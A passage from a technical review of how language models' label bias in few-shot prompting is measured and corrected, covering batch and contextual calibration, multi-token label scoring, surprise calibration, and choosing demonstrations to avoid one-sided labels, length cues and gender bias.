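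Dividing by the average probability and subtracting the average log-probability give different cut-offs, although Zhou and colleagues treat them as equivalent. Suppose three reviews have probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 of being positive. Dividing by the average probability puts the cut-off at 0.83, so the second review counts as positive. Subtracting the average log-probability puts it at about 0.92, so the same review counts as negative.

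### When one class dominates the batch

Batch calibration treats any imbalance in the average label probabilities across a batch as bias, even when the imbalance reflects the data. If 90 of 100 reviews are positive and an unbiased model classifies all of them correctly, batch calibration would still treat a higher average probability for "positive" as bias.

| Reviews | Number | P(positive) | P(positive) after batch calibration |
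|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly positive | 60 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Mildly positive | 30 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Negative | 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The average probability of "positive" is 0.805, which becomes the new cut-off. The 30 mildly positive reviews fall below it, so they are misclassified and accuracy drops from 100% to 70%, which is lower than the 90% from answering "positive" every time.

A biased model on a balanced batch and an unbiased model on a lopsided one can produce the same average probabilities. Someone who knows the true share of each class can account for this by dividing each class's average by its share before using it as a divisor. Here the divisors would be 0.805/0.90 for "positive" and 0.195/0.10 for "negative", and a mildly positive review would get a "positive" probability of 0.87. If the shares are unknown, the averages can come from a small labelled sample with equal numbers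 of each class, as long as its texts resemble the real queries.

Prototypical calibration tries to learn the shares from the outputs. It fits a Gaussian mixture model to the label probabilities, much as Liang and colleagues' filter does with its scores, and uses one cluster for each label. Zhou and colleagues found that the clusters did not match the classes on QNLI. They consider the method prone to overfitting, especially when there are many labels.

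### Option letters

Label bias also affects multiple-choice questions, because a model may prefer the letter A regardless of which answer it labels. Reordering the answers helps separate this preference from the effect of their content. Suppose a model judges which of two answers is better. It gives A a probability of 0.8 when the better answer is labeled A, and 0.4 when the answers are swapped. The log-odds of A are 1.39 and −0.41, with an average of 0.49. Each answer was labeled A once, so the effect of content cancels in the average, and 0.49 estimates the preference for the letter. Subtracting 0.49 from the log-odds of A in each order gives the better answer a probability of 0.71 both times.

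PriDe (2023) estimates one such preference for all questions, so a user can measure it on some questions and apply the estimate to the rest. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares PriDe with training a model to give the same answer in every order of the options. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, where the model judges pairs of chatbot answers. Consistency is the share of pairs for which the verdict stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

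| Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, direct verdict | 59.6 | 25.2 |
| With PriDe | 65.6 | 46.2 |
| Uncorrected, reasoning before the verdict | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| Trained for consistency, direct verdict | 75.1 | 85.5 |

PriDe helped, but letting the model reason first helped more, and training helped most. On JudgeBench, a harder set of comparisons, PriDe raised accuracy from 35.0% to 49.1%, about the same as guessing, while consistency fell from 34.8% to 16.2%. A judge that picked at random would be consistent half the time, so the model still chose mostly by letter or position. A single fixed offset evidently did not capture this preference on those questions.

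### Labels with several tokens

The calculations so far treat a label as a single token, but "very positive" has two and some labels have many more. Earlier methods often used only the first token, which cannot distinguish "very positive" from "very negative". Using all the tokens brings back the problem of length. Multiplying their probabilities favours short labels, and averaging them favours familiar phrases.

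Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, combine the average with a content-free input. For a label y with n tokens, their score is:

score = [P(y | query)]^(1/n) / [P(y | content-free input)]^(1/n)

For a label of n tokens, the n-th root of its probability equals e^(−L), where L is the label's average loss per token. The logarithm of the score is therefore the label's per-token loss after the content-free input minus its per-token loss after the query. This difference is the pointwise mutual information per token, with the demonstrations and a content-free input as the baseline.

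They illustrate the method with an absurd extra label, the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* ("it was the best of times…"). The query is "This product has completely changed my life for the better!", and the right label is "very positive". Llama 3.1 8B gave these probabilities:

| Label | Product of token probabilities | Averaged over tokens | Product, contextual calibration | Averaged, contextual calibration |
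|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very positive" | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| "positive" | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| The Dickens passage | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Only the last version picks the right label. Contextual calibration without averaging fails because small changes in token probability multiply over a long label. If a real query makes each token 10% more probable than "N/A" does, the probability of a one-token label rises by a factor of 1.1 and that of a 60-token label by a factor of about 300.

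The effect is just as large on real datasets. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested Llama 3.1 8B on eight classification tasks with 4 to 150 labels, using five demonstrations. The figures are macro-F1 scores, which give each class equal weight and are lowered by both missed and wrongly assigned labels.

| Source of the offset | Product of token probabilities | Averaged over tokens |
|---|---|---|
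| No correction | 54.2 | 54.7 |
| Content-free input | 15.4 | 63.5 |
| Random in-domain words | 17.7 | 65.6 |
| Batch average | 22.2 | 65.9 |

Averaging affects the results far more here than the source of the offset does. Across five models, the version with content-free inputs beat the next-best method in the main comparison by 6.9 to 8.8 points on average.

That version did worse than no correction on news topics and on film reviews with five grades. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think this is because five demonstrations already show the model every label on these tasks, which makes calibration unnecessary. But the content-free inputs seem to be the problem, because calibrating with the batch average did help in their results. On the film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.5 with the batch average, compared with 42.3 without correction and 38.2 with content-free inputs.

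Scoring whole labels requires the probability of every token in every label. Some commercial services return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so the method mainly suits models that users can run themselves.

### Prompts that change with every query

TopK selects new demonstrations for each query, so the prompt's bias toward certain labels can change each time. Measuring that bias again for every query takes a lot of compute. Using three content-free inputs per query roughly triples the number of model runs, and using a fresh reference batch for each prompt requires even more.

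Tan and colleagues estimate the offset from information the model produces anyway. Just before it reads a demonstration's label, the model has a probability for each possible label, given that demonstration's text and all the earlier demonstrations. The surprise of the recorded label is:

surprise = −log P(recorded label | its query, earlier demonstrations)

A label with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.2 has a surprise of 1.61. In Bayesian terms, an expected label should barely change the model's estimate of how common each class is, while an unexpected one should change it more. To check this, Tan and colleagues added different demonstrations to a fixed prompt on four two-label datasets and measured the tilt with batch calibration. The more surprising a demonstration was, the further it moved the tilt towards its own label, whether positive or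 negative.

Tan and colleagues' method, Surprise Calibration, turns each demonstration into a list with one number per label. The recorded label gets its surprise, a positive number, and every other label gets its log-probability, a negative number. A small recurrent network processes the lists in order and outputs an adjustment for each label, which the method adds to the label's log-probability for the new query. They train the network on queries with known answers.

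They tested it on eight datasets with three demonstrations per prompt, chosen by word overlap with the query.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction (accuracy, %) | 74.11 | 77.42 |
| Content-free inputs for every query | −1.29 | +0.78 |
| Batch calibration | +2.40 | +1.41 |
| Linear probe calibration | +2.66 | +2.20 |
| Surprise Calibration | +4.59 | +3.54 |

The fairest comparison for Surprise Calibration is linear probe calibration, which also learns from labelled data but applies the same correction to every prompt. Surprise Calibration beat it by 1.93 and 1.34 points, though MNLI accounts for half of the gain on the larger model. On four of the harder datasets, with ten demonstrations, Surprise Calibration averaged 72.09%. A version of batch calibration that re-estimates the offset for each prompt from five labelled examples per class averaged 72.06%, but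 it needs more computation.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from surprise. In one test, Tan and colleagues set every number in the lists to 1 or −1, which leaves only the labels and their order. Accuracy fell by less than a point on SST-2, MRPC and QNLI, and rose from 76.33% to 77.02% on MNLI. On these four datasets, the network seems to do about as well without a measure of how unexpected the labels were.

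The method needs labelled data, which limits where it is useful. The training sets in these experiments had between 1,564 and 15,000 examples, although on RTE the method beat the uncorrected model across a wide range of training-set sizes. Wrong labels could also cause difficulty. Surprise is the loss L(y|x) measured after the earlier demonstrations, so a high value can also mean that the label is wrong. Tan and colleagues did not test pools with wrong labels.

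### Recency and anti-recency

While measuring surprise, Tan and colleagues found that adding a demonstration tended to shift the model's overall bias away from that demonstration's label. They call this anti-recency bias, the opposite of the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues measured in GPT-3. On MRPC, the effect faded as the number of demonstrations rose from 3 to 20.

Guo and Yuan saw something similar when the labels in a prompt alternated. Prompts with an odd number of demonstrations ended on the positive label and had one more positive demonstration than negative, so recency bias and majority-label bias both predict more positive answers than with an even number. Several models gave fewer. With "clean/toxic", for example, iLLaDA answered "clean", the positive label, at most 5% of the time after an odd number of demonstrations and 18 to 99% of the time after an even number. The pattern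 did not appear when all the demonstrations with one label came first. A fixed rule that discounts the last label would therefore help some models and prompts and harm others, so it is better to measure the offset.

### Repairing collapsed prompts

Guo and Yuan also compared the corrections in 45 cases of label collapse, where a model gave the same label to at least 80% of the queries. Each prompt had eight demonstrations, and the queries were split evenly between the two classes. All the corrections subtract a reference point from the separation, which is the log-odds of the two labels.

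| Reference point | Cases brought back to balance (of 45) |
|---|---|
| The same query without demonstrations | 4 |
| Content-free inputs | 16 |
| Random in-domain words | 16 |
| Batch average | 45 |

Batch calibration restored accuracy in only 36 of its 45 cases. In the other nine, the model's probabilities no longer distinguished positive from negative queries, which subtracting a constant cannot fix. Subtracting the average usually leaves queries on both sides of the cut-off, so balanced answers are almost guaranteed and are weak evidence that accuracy has been restored. The test also suited batch calibration because the classes were exactly balanced.

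The result of 4 comes from an unusual form of pointwise mutual information. Guo and Yuan used the whole query without the demonstrations as the baseline, whereas Holtzman and colleagues used a short, neutral piece of the prompt. Subtracting the whole query's baseline can remove the query's evidence for a label along with the bias. Suppose a positive review has a separation of 6 with demonstrations and 3 without, and a negative one has 4 and 1. Both differences are 3, so the two reviews become indistinguishable. This variant also unbalanced 5 of 41 cases that had been fine, compared with 2 for content-free inputs.

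Content-free inputs usually identified the direction of the bias but underestimated its size. If the average separation is 6 and "N/A" gives 3, subtracting 3 leaves a separation of 3, or odds of about 20 to 1. Among the 38 most severe cases, the correction never worked when the content-free value was less than 55% of the average separation, and it worked in four of the five cases where it was at least 80%. Adding demonstrations could also make the correction fail. With "positive/negative", it kept LLaDA balanced up to 16 demonstrations, but by 24 the model was again answering "positive" every time.

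The gap was wider with four labels. Of 894 collapsed cases on news topics, batch calibration repaired 824 and content-free inputs repaired 49. Guo and Yuan also tested length-normalised scoring of whole labels, which repaired none of 15 collapsed cases. They describe averaging over tokens but not dividing by a content-free baseline, so they may not have tested the full method of Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense.

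These figures are for probabilities from a single pass through the model. When Guo and Yuan applied the content-free correction at each step of a diffusion model's text generation, it cleanly repaired only 4 of 96 conditions.

### A test on computer logs

Batch calibration was much less successful in a more practical test. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, asked two models, with 14 and 22 billion parameters, whether short extracts from computer logs showed a fault. Half of the extracts showed one. They counted a set-up as badly one-sided if the model reported a fault in fewer than 15% or more than 85% of cases. Each row of the table covers two models on four datasets.

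| Prompt | No correction | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three similar labelled examples | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Total | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

The batch figures are surprising because batch calibration rebalanced every collapsed case in Guo and Yuan's two-label tests. A few extreme values could explain them. If 90 queries have a separation of 5 and 10 have −20, the average is 2.5, and 90% of the queries are still above it. Subtracting the median instead would avoid this, but it also assumes balanced classes. Patel and colleagues do not report the distribution of separations, so a difference in how they applied the method could also be the cause.

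The bottom row is the more useful result. For each query, the researchers retrieved the three most similar log extracts with their correct labels, and the answers were never badly one-sided, even without correction. Adding contextual calibration made two of the eight set-ups worse. Patel and colleagues suggest that relevant examples help because they change with the query, unlike a fixed offset. But balanced answers are not necessarily correct, and the comparison also changes the number of examples from two to three.

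## Selecting examples so that the set does not mislead

A prompt can mislead a model even when every demonstration has the right answer. Four correctly labelled reviews may all be positive, or the positive ones may all be longer than the negative ones, and the model can treat either pattern as part of the task. A filter that scores entries one at a time can't detect either pattern. Calibration can correct an overall bias towards one label, but not a false link between a label and a feature of the text.

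### Why the nearest examples often share a label

Similar texts tend to have the same label, so TopK often selects examples that all have one label. Suppose a pool has two equally common labels, and each neighbour of a query independently has a 0.8 chance of sharing the query's true label. Four neighbours then all have the same label 41% of the time, compared with 12.5% for four random entries. In more than 99% of these sets of neighbours, the shared label is the right answer, so the model's bias toward the majority label helps.

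If 40% of the recorded labels are wrong at random, a neighbour's label matches the query's true label with probability only 0.56. One-sided sets become rarer, at 14% of all sets, but 28% of them point to the wrong answer. Clustered errors would be worse, because all four neighbours could be mislabelled together.

*Z-ICL* (2022) calls this tendency the copying effect. When a demonstration was identical to the query, models repeated its label in most cases, whether the label was right or wrong. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* also put the query among the demonstrations, but a single copy was not enough to make models repeat its label reliably. One mislabelled neighbour may therefore do limited harm, but the danger is greater when several share the same wrong label.

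If copying is common, the ideal demonstrations have the query's true label, but that label isn't known in advance. *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) approximates this ideal by choosing demonstrations that have one of the labels the model is uncertain between. On average, 44.2% of the demonstrations chosen this way had the query's true label, compared with 30.9% for plain retrieval.

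### Matching labels with a small model

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Select*, use a small trained classifier to estimate the label instead. Their method, TopK + L2D (label distribution divergence), has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, by default RoBERTa, on the labelled training data.
2. Retrieve the 30 training texts most similar to the query.
3. Use the small model to estimate label probabilities for the query (P) and for each candidate (Q).
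4. Rerank the candidates by a mix of similarity and agreement between P and Q, and keep the best eight.

The measure of disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) log₂[P(c)/M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log₂[Q(c)/M(c)]

The sums run over the labels c. D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common. The final score is:

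score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × (1 − D)

Jiang and colleagues set α to 0.5. In an invented example, the small model gives an ambiguous review a 0.60 probability of being positive.

| Candidate | Similarity | P(positive) | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly positive review | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Mixed review | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The mixed review is selected even though it is less similar. An ambiguous query therefore tends to get ambiguous demonstrations, and a clearly positive query gets clearly positive ones.

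The next table shows accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B. Besides datasets from earlier sections, it includes CR (product reviews), Subj (sentences classed as subjective or objective), SST-5 (film reviews graded on a five-point scale) and AgNews (news topics). ConE, a rival method, picks the demonstrations that make the query itself most predictable to the model.

| Dataset | TopK | TopK + ConE | TopK + L2D |
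|---|---|---|---|
| AgNews | 75.71 | 80.95 | 78.20 |
| CR | 93.62 | 93.88 | 94.68 |
| SST-2 | 96.05 | 95.61 | 96.49 |
| SST-5 | 50.23 | 48.91 | 54.30 |
| Subj | 92.45 | 90.75 | 95.15 |
| MNLI | 80.01 | 78.61 | 83.48 |
| QNLI | 82.76 | 84.26 | 85.45 |
| Average | 81.55 | 81.85 | 83.96 |

L2D improved on TopK on every dataset, by 2.4 points on average, and scored below ConE only on AgNews. The gain on CR amounts to four of 376 test sentences. The gain on SST-2 is uncertain because plain TopK scored 94.07 there, not 96.05, in a separate test of the method's components.

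#### Whether the small model's errors reach the prompt

If the small model misjudges a query, L2D favours demonstrations that support the mistake. Jiang and colleagues compared three small models on CR, SST-2, SST-5 and Subj. The figures are average accuracies when Gemma-2-2B or Phi-3-mini gives the final answers.

| Small model | On its own | Guiding Gemma | Guiding Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.67 | 79.05 | 79.58 |
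| RoBERTa | 84.02 | 79.33 | 79.76 |
| DeBERTa | 86.65 | 80.28 | 80.19 |

Better small models gave better final answers, so some of the small models' errors probably carry over. But DeBERTa's 2.6-point lead over RoBERTa shrank to 0.4 to 1.0 points in the final answers. The larger model also avoids some of the small model's mistakes. On SST-2, BERT alone got 8.4% of the reviews wrong, while Phi-3 with BERT's guidance got 5.7% wrong, so Phi-3 must have been right on at least 32% of the reviews that BERT got wrong. A direct test would compare the larger model's accuracy with and without L2D on only the queries that the small model gets wrong.

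Every small model in the table did better on its own than the larger model it guided, so a user with enough labelled data to train a small model might simply use its answers. The case for L2D is better with a stronger language model. Qwen2.5-7B guided by RoBERTa averaged 85.2 on these four tasks, against 84.0 for RoBERTa alone, though DeBERTa alone scored higher than both.

L2D doesn't clearly protect against wrong annotations either. Its formula uses the small model's estimate for a candidate's text, not its recorded label, so a positive review labeled "negative" can rank first for a positive query. The small model might give that review a low probability of being positive, but only because it learned the wrong label in training.

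### Pairs with opposite labels

Matching depends on queries that resemble the pool. In *Comparable Demonstrations Are Important in In-Context Learning*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the two differ. Using demonstrations from IMDb film reviews, they had GPT-3.5 classify 500 reviews each from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon.

They also tried a set made of pairs in which a person had edited a text just enough to reverse its label. One pair consists of "I like this movie, I never get tired of watching it" (positive) and "I hate this movie, I am very tired of watching it" (negative). Both sentences have eleven words and the same subject, so neither length nor topic can explain the different labels. The table shows accuracy with 12 demonstrations.

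| Demonstrations | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.6 | 91.0 | 85.4 |
| Nearest | 96.3 | 83.8 | 81.6 |
| Nearest within each label | 96.3 | 91.0 | 84.4 |
| Edited pairs, random | 95.4 | 94.4 | 90.8 |
| Edited pairs, nearest | 96.4 | 93.8 | 90.2 |

On Yelp, nearest selection scored 7.2 points lower than random selection, and choosing the nearest examples within each label closed the gap. One-sided labels therefore seem to have caused most of the drop. A film review may be close to a restaurant review because both mention food, which is little evidence of whether either is positive. On IMDb, choosing within each label made no difference.

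Random edited pairs outperformed ordinary random demonstrations on Yelp and Amazon with 4, 8 and 12 in the prompt, and the gap widened as the prompt included more. On natural language inference, the selection rules differed less, mostly by under three points.

Fan and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to infer the task from four demonstrations and write it as an instruction. They judged 100 instructions per selection rule by hand. Some were too narrow ("Read the review of comedy…") and others too vague ("give an overall evaluation"). Edited pairs produced far fewer bad instructions, while selecting the nearest examples did surprisingly poorly.

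Qiu and colleagues found that reviews edited to reverse their labels lowered accuracy, but they replaced original reviews with edited ones. Fan and colleagues show the two versions together, and the comparison within each pair may be what helps. Editing by hand is expensive, but a prompt needs only a few pairs, and current language models could probably draft them for a person to check.

### Text length as an accidental cue

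A set with equal numbers of each label can still contain other patterns, such as a link between label and text length. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, built prompts with eight demonstrations per label, using the longest texts of one label and the shortest of the other. They tested five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters on seven two-label datasets. For the SST-2 dataset, the long inputs had about 60 words and the short ones 10, including the template.

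They then sorted the test texts into six groups by length and measured accuracy for each label. Accuracy fell on texts whose length did not fit the pattern in the prompt. If the positive demonstrations were long, for example, the model did worse on short positive texts. The effect generally appeared with about eight or more demonstrations and usually grew as the prompt got longer. In the OPT family, from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, larger models were not consistently more or less susceptible.

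Schoch and Ji saw the bias even when average lengths differed only slightly. On HANS, a set of inference problems built to expose superficial shortcuts, they describe the difference as about three tokens, but it is only 1.6 to 2.3 in their own length figures.

Random selection seldom separates the labels perfectly by length. With four texts per label, the chance that all the texts with one label are longer than all those with the other is 2 in 70, about 3%. But length is only one of many possible cues, and with 20 independent cues of this kind, the chance that at least one separates the labels perfectly is about 44%. Also, if texts with one label tend to be longer in the pool itself, most prompts drawn from it will show the same pattern.

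Schoch and Ji also tested demonstrations as a remedy. They fine-tuned models on data with a length pattern, then prompted them with demonstrations that were either chosen at random or had the opposite pattern. Random demonstrations largely removed the bias, but those with the opposite pattern overcorrected and created a new bias in the other direction.

The topic and meaning of examples can mislead in the same way. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing In-Context Learning by Instructing LLMs How to Follow Demonstrations*, note that a sentence praising a faster software update, labeled "positive", could illustrate better features, a good user experience or high stability. Even when every prompt contained equal numbers of each label, accuracy on IMDb ranged from 47.6% to 92.6% across 200 combinations of demonstrations and order.

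### Balanced or matched labels

A balanced set gives each label the same number of demonstrations, while a matched set favours the query's probable label. Balance is easy to combine with other selection rules. *TraceLLM* (2026), which uses language models to link software requirements, treats it as a constraint on any selection method. In a set of four, for example, a rule that favours variety would pick the two most varied positive examples and the two most varied negative ones.

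Example selection most clearly needs some correction when the pool is imbalanced. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Imbalanced Annotations for Effective In-Context Learning*, made the largest class in a pool up to 100 times as big as the smallest and tested on balanced queries. With 16 demonstrations, TopK's average accuracy on four tasks fell from 59.93% to 48.65%. But in another of their tests, choosing the same number of demonstrations from every class lowered accuracy from 45.10% to 42.46%.

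This appears to conflict with the Yelp result, but the number of labels differs. In a balanced prompt, half of the demonstrations have the query's label when there are two labels, but only a fifth do with Yelp's five review grades, and the rest displace examples closer to the query. The Yelp queries also came from the same source as the pool, which makes similarity a better guide to the label.

Gao and colleagues got better results from a softer correction, which multiplies each candidate's similarity by a class weight tuned on a small balanced sample. With the most imbalanced pool, this raised TopK from 48.65% to 52.83% and random selection from 39.90% to 51.01%. Random selection recovered completely, but TopK regained only about a third of its loss. This is probably because a rare class has so few examples that even the nearest one may be far from the query, which reweighting cannot change.

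Matching is therefore the better choice when the labels are reliable and new queries resemble the pool. Balance is safer when queries come from elsewhere or when one fixed prompt has to serve every query. Ahmad and colleagues tested such a prompt and found that a judge given mostly "Yes" samples accepted too many answers. Balance is also safer when the labels are doubtful, because a matched set can repeat the same error several times. With only two labels, choosing the nearest examples within each label takes little effort and seems a sensible default.

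### When there is only one example

A prompt with only one demonstration cannot be balanced, so the demonstration's label matters more. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* measured this on MNLI, QNLI and SciTail (a set of science questions), with ten random choices of demonstration per condition. An "entailment" example usually gave the best results, but its advantage was statistically significant in only six of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Mistral showed no significant effect on any of the three datasets.

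The study also compared how often models predicted each label with how often that label was the right answer. It used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true shares. For Llama 3.1 on what seems to be QNLI, the distance was 0.141 without examples, 0.007 with an entailment example and 0.296 with a "not entailment" example. (The paper lists these figures under MNLI, but they cover only two labels, so two rows are probably swapped.) Half of QNLI's pairs are entailments, so a distance of 0.296 means that one label received about 80% of the predictions.

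On MNLI, which has three equally common labels, a single "neutral" example raised Llama 3.2's distance from 0.260 to 0.607. A model that always gave the same label would score 0.667. Gemma 2 was nearly unbiased without examples (0.014), and adding a single example of any kind made its shares less accurate.

The paper suggests that entailment examples carry more useful information. They may instead offset a model's existing bias against answering "entailment", in which case which label's examples work best would depend on the model's initial bias. Comparing that bias with the label of the best example across many models would help decide between the two explanations.

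The paper concludes that a few representative examples are often enough, but its results are mixed. The best scores came from 10 or 15 examples in seven of the 15 combinations, and from a single entailment example in four, all with Llama models. On MNLI, Phi-4-mini almost always gave the same answer with up to five examples, but reached an F1 score of 0.81 with 15.

### Gender and race

A set of demonstrations can also affect how well a model treats different groups of people. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Silent Amplifier*. They varied the names and pronouns in sentences such as "He feels happy", then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the sentences in more natural language. Models had to label each sentence as anger, fear, joy or sadness. Another test used toxic and non-toxic online comments.

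They measured gender bias in several ways. The recall gap is the largest difference between women and men in how often the model recognises a given label correctly. The error gap is the largest difference between women and men in how often the model mistakes one given label for another. The table shows averages for OPT-13B.

| Selection rule | Emotion: accuracy | Emotion: recall gap | Emotion: error gap | Toxicity: accuracy | Toxicity: error gap |
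|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Perplexity | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Similarity | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| DPP | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.15 |

Higher accuracy did not reliably bring lower bias. On toxicity, DPP had both higher accuracy and a larger error gap than random selection with all five models tested. On emotions, DPP was more accurate than random selection with all four models, and its average bias was no higher with any of them.

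The claim that selection amplifies bias rests mainly on worst cases. Guo and colleagues find that the highest bias across random seeds often rises when demonstrations are added. Some rise is likely even if the average stays the same, because changing the demonstrations makes results vary more. For example, if the average gap is 0.15 with or without demonstrations, but the standard deviation is 0.03 without them and 0.08 with them, the highest of ten results will be about 0.20 without them and 0.27 with them. The worst case still matters to anyone who deploys a single fixed prompt, because that prompt could be the most biased one.

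In one such case, OPT-6.7B without demonstrations recognised sadness in 52% of the sad sentences about women and 68% of those about men. With demonstrations, it recognised sadness in 88% of those about women and 42% of those about men, and it labelled 54% of the sad sentences about men as fear.

Balancing the genders in the prompt helped only partly. With OPT-6.7B, it lowered the worst recall gap from 0.468 to 0.333, but the average recall gap fell only from 0.18 to 0.17, and the average error gap rose from 0.20 to 0.21. A prompt with equal numbers of men and women can still have all its sad sentences about women, so gender, like text length, has to be balanced within each label.

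Work on occupational stereotypes supports balancing examples that fit a stereotype with examples that contradict it. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) used sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two workers. GPT-3 was least biased when the 16 demonstrations were split equally between the two types, and shuffling them worked better than putting either type last. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) gave Llama 3 8B up to 100 demonstrations and found that stereotypical sets produced less fair results than mixed or counter-stereotypical ones as the number of demonstrations grew.

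Guo and colleagues propose a correction that places a few learned vectors before the prompt. They train the vectors so that the model represents sentences more similarly when they express the same emotion about different genders. With OPT-6.7B, switching from random selection to DPP lowered the worst recall gap from 0.468 to 0.273, without training or gender labels. Adding the learned vectors lowered it further, to 0.250, without reducing accuracy.
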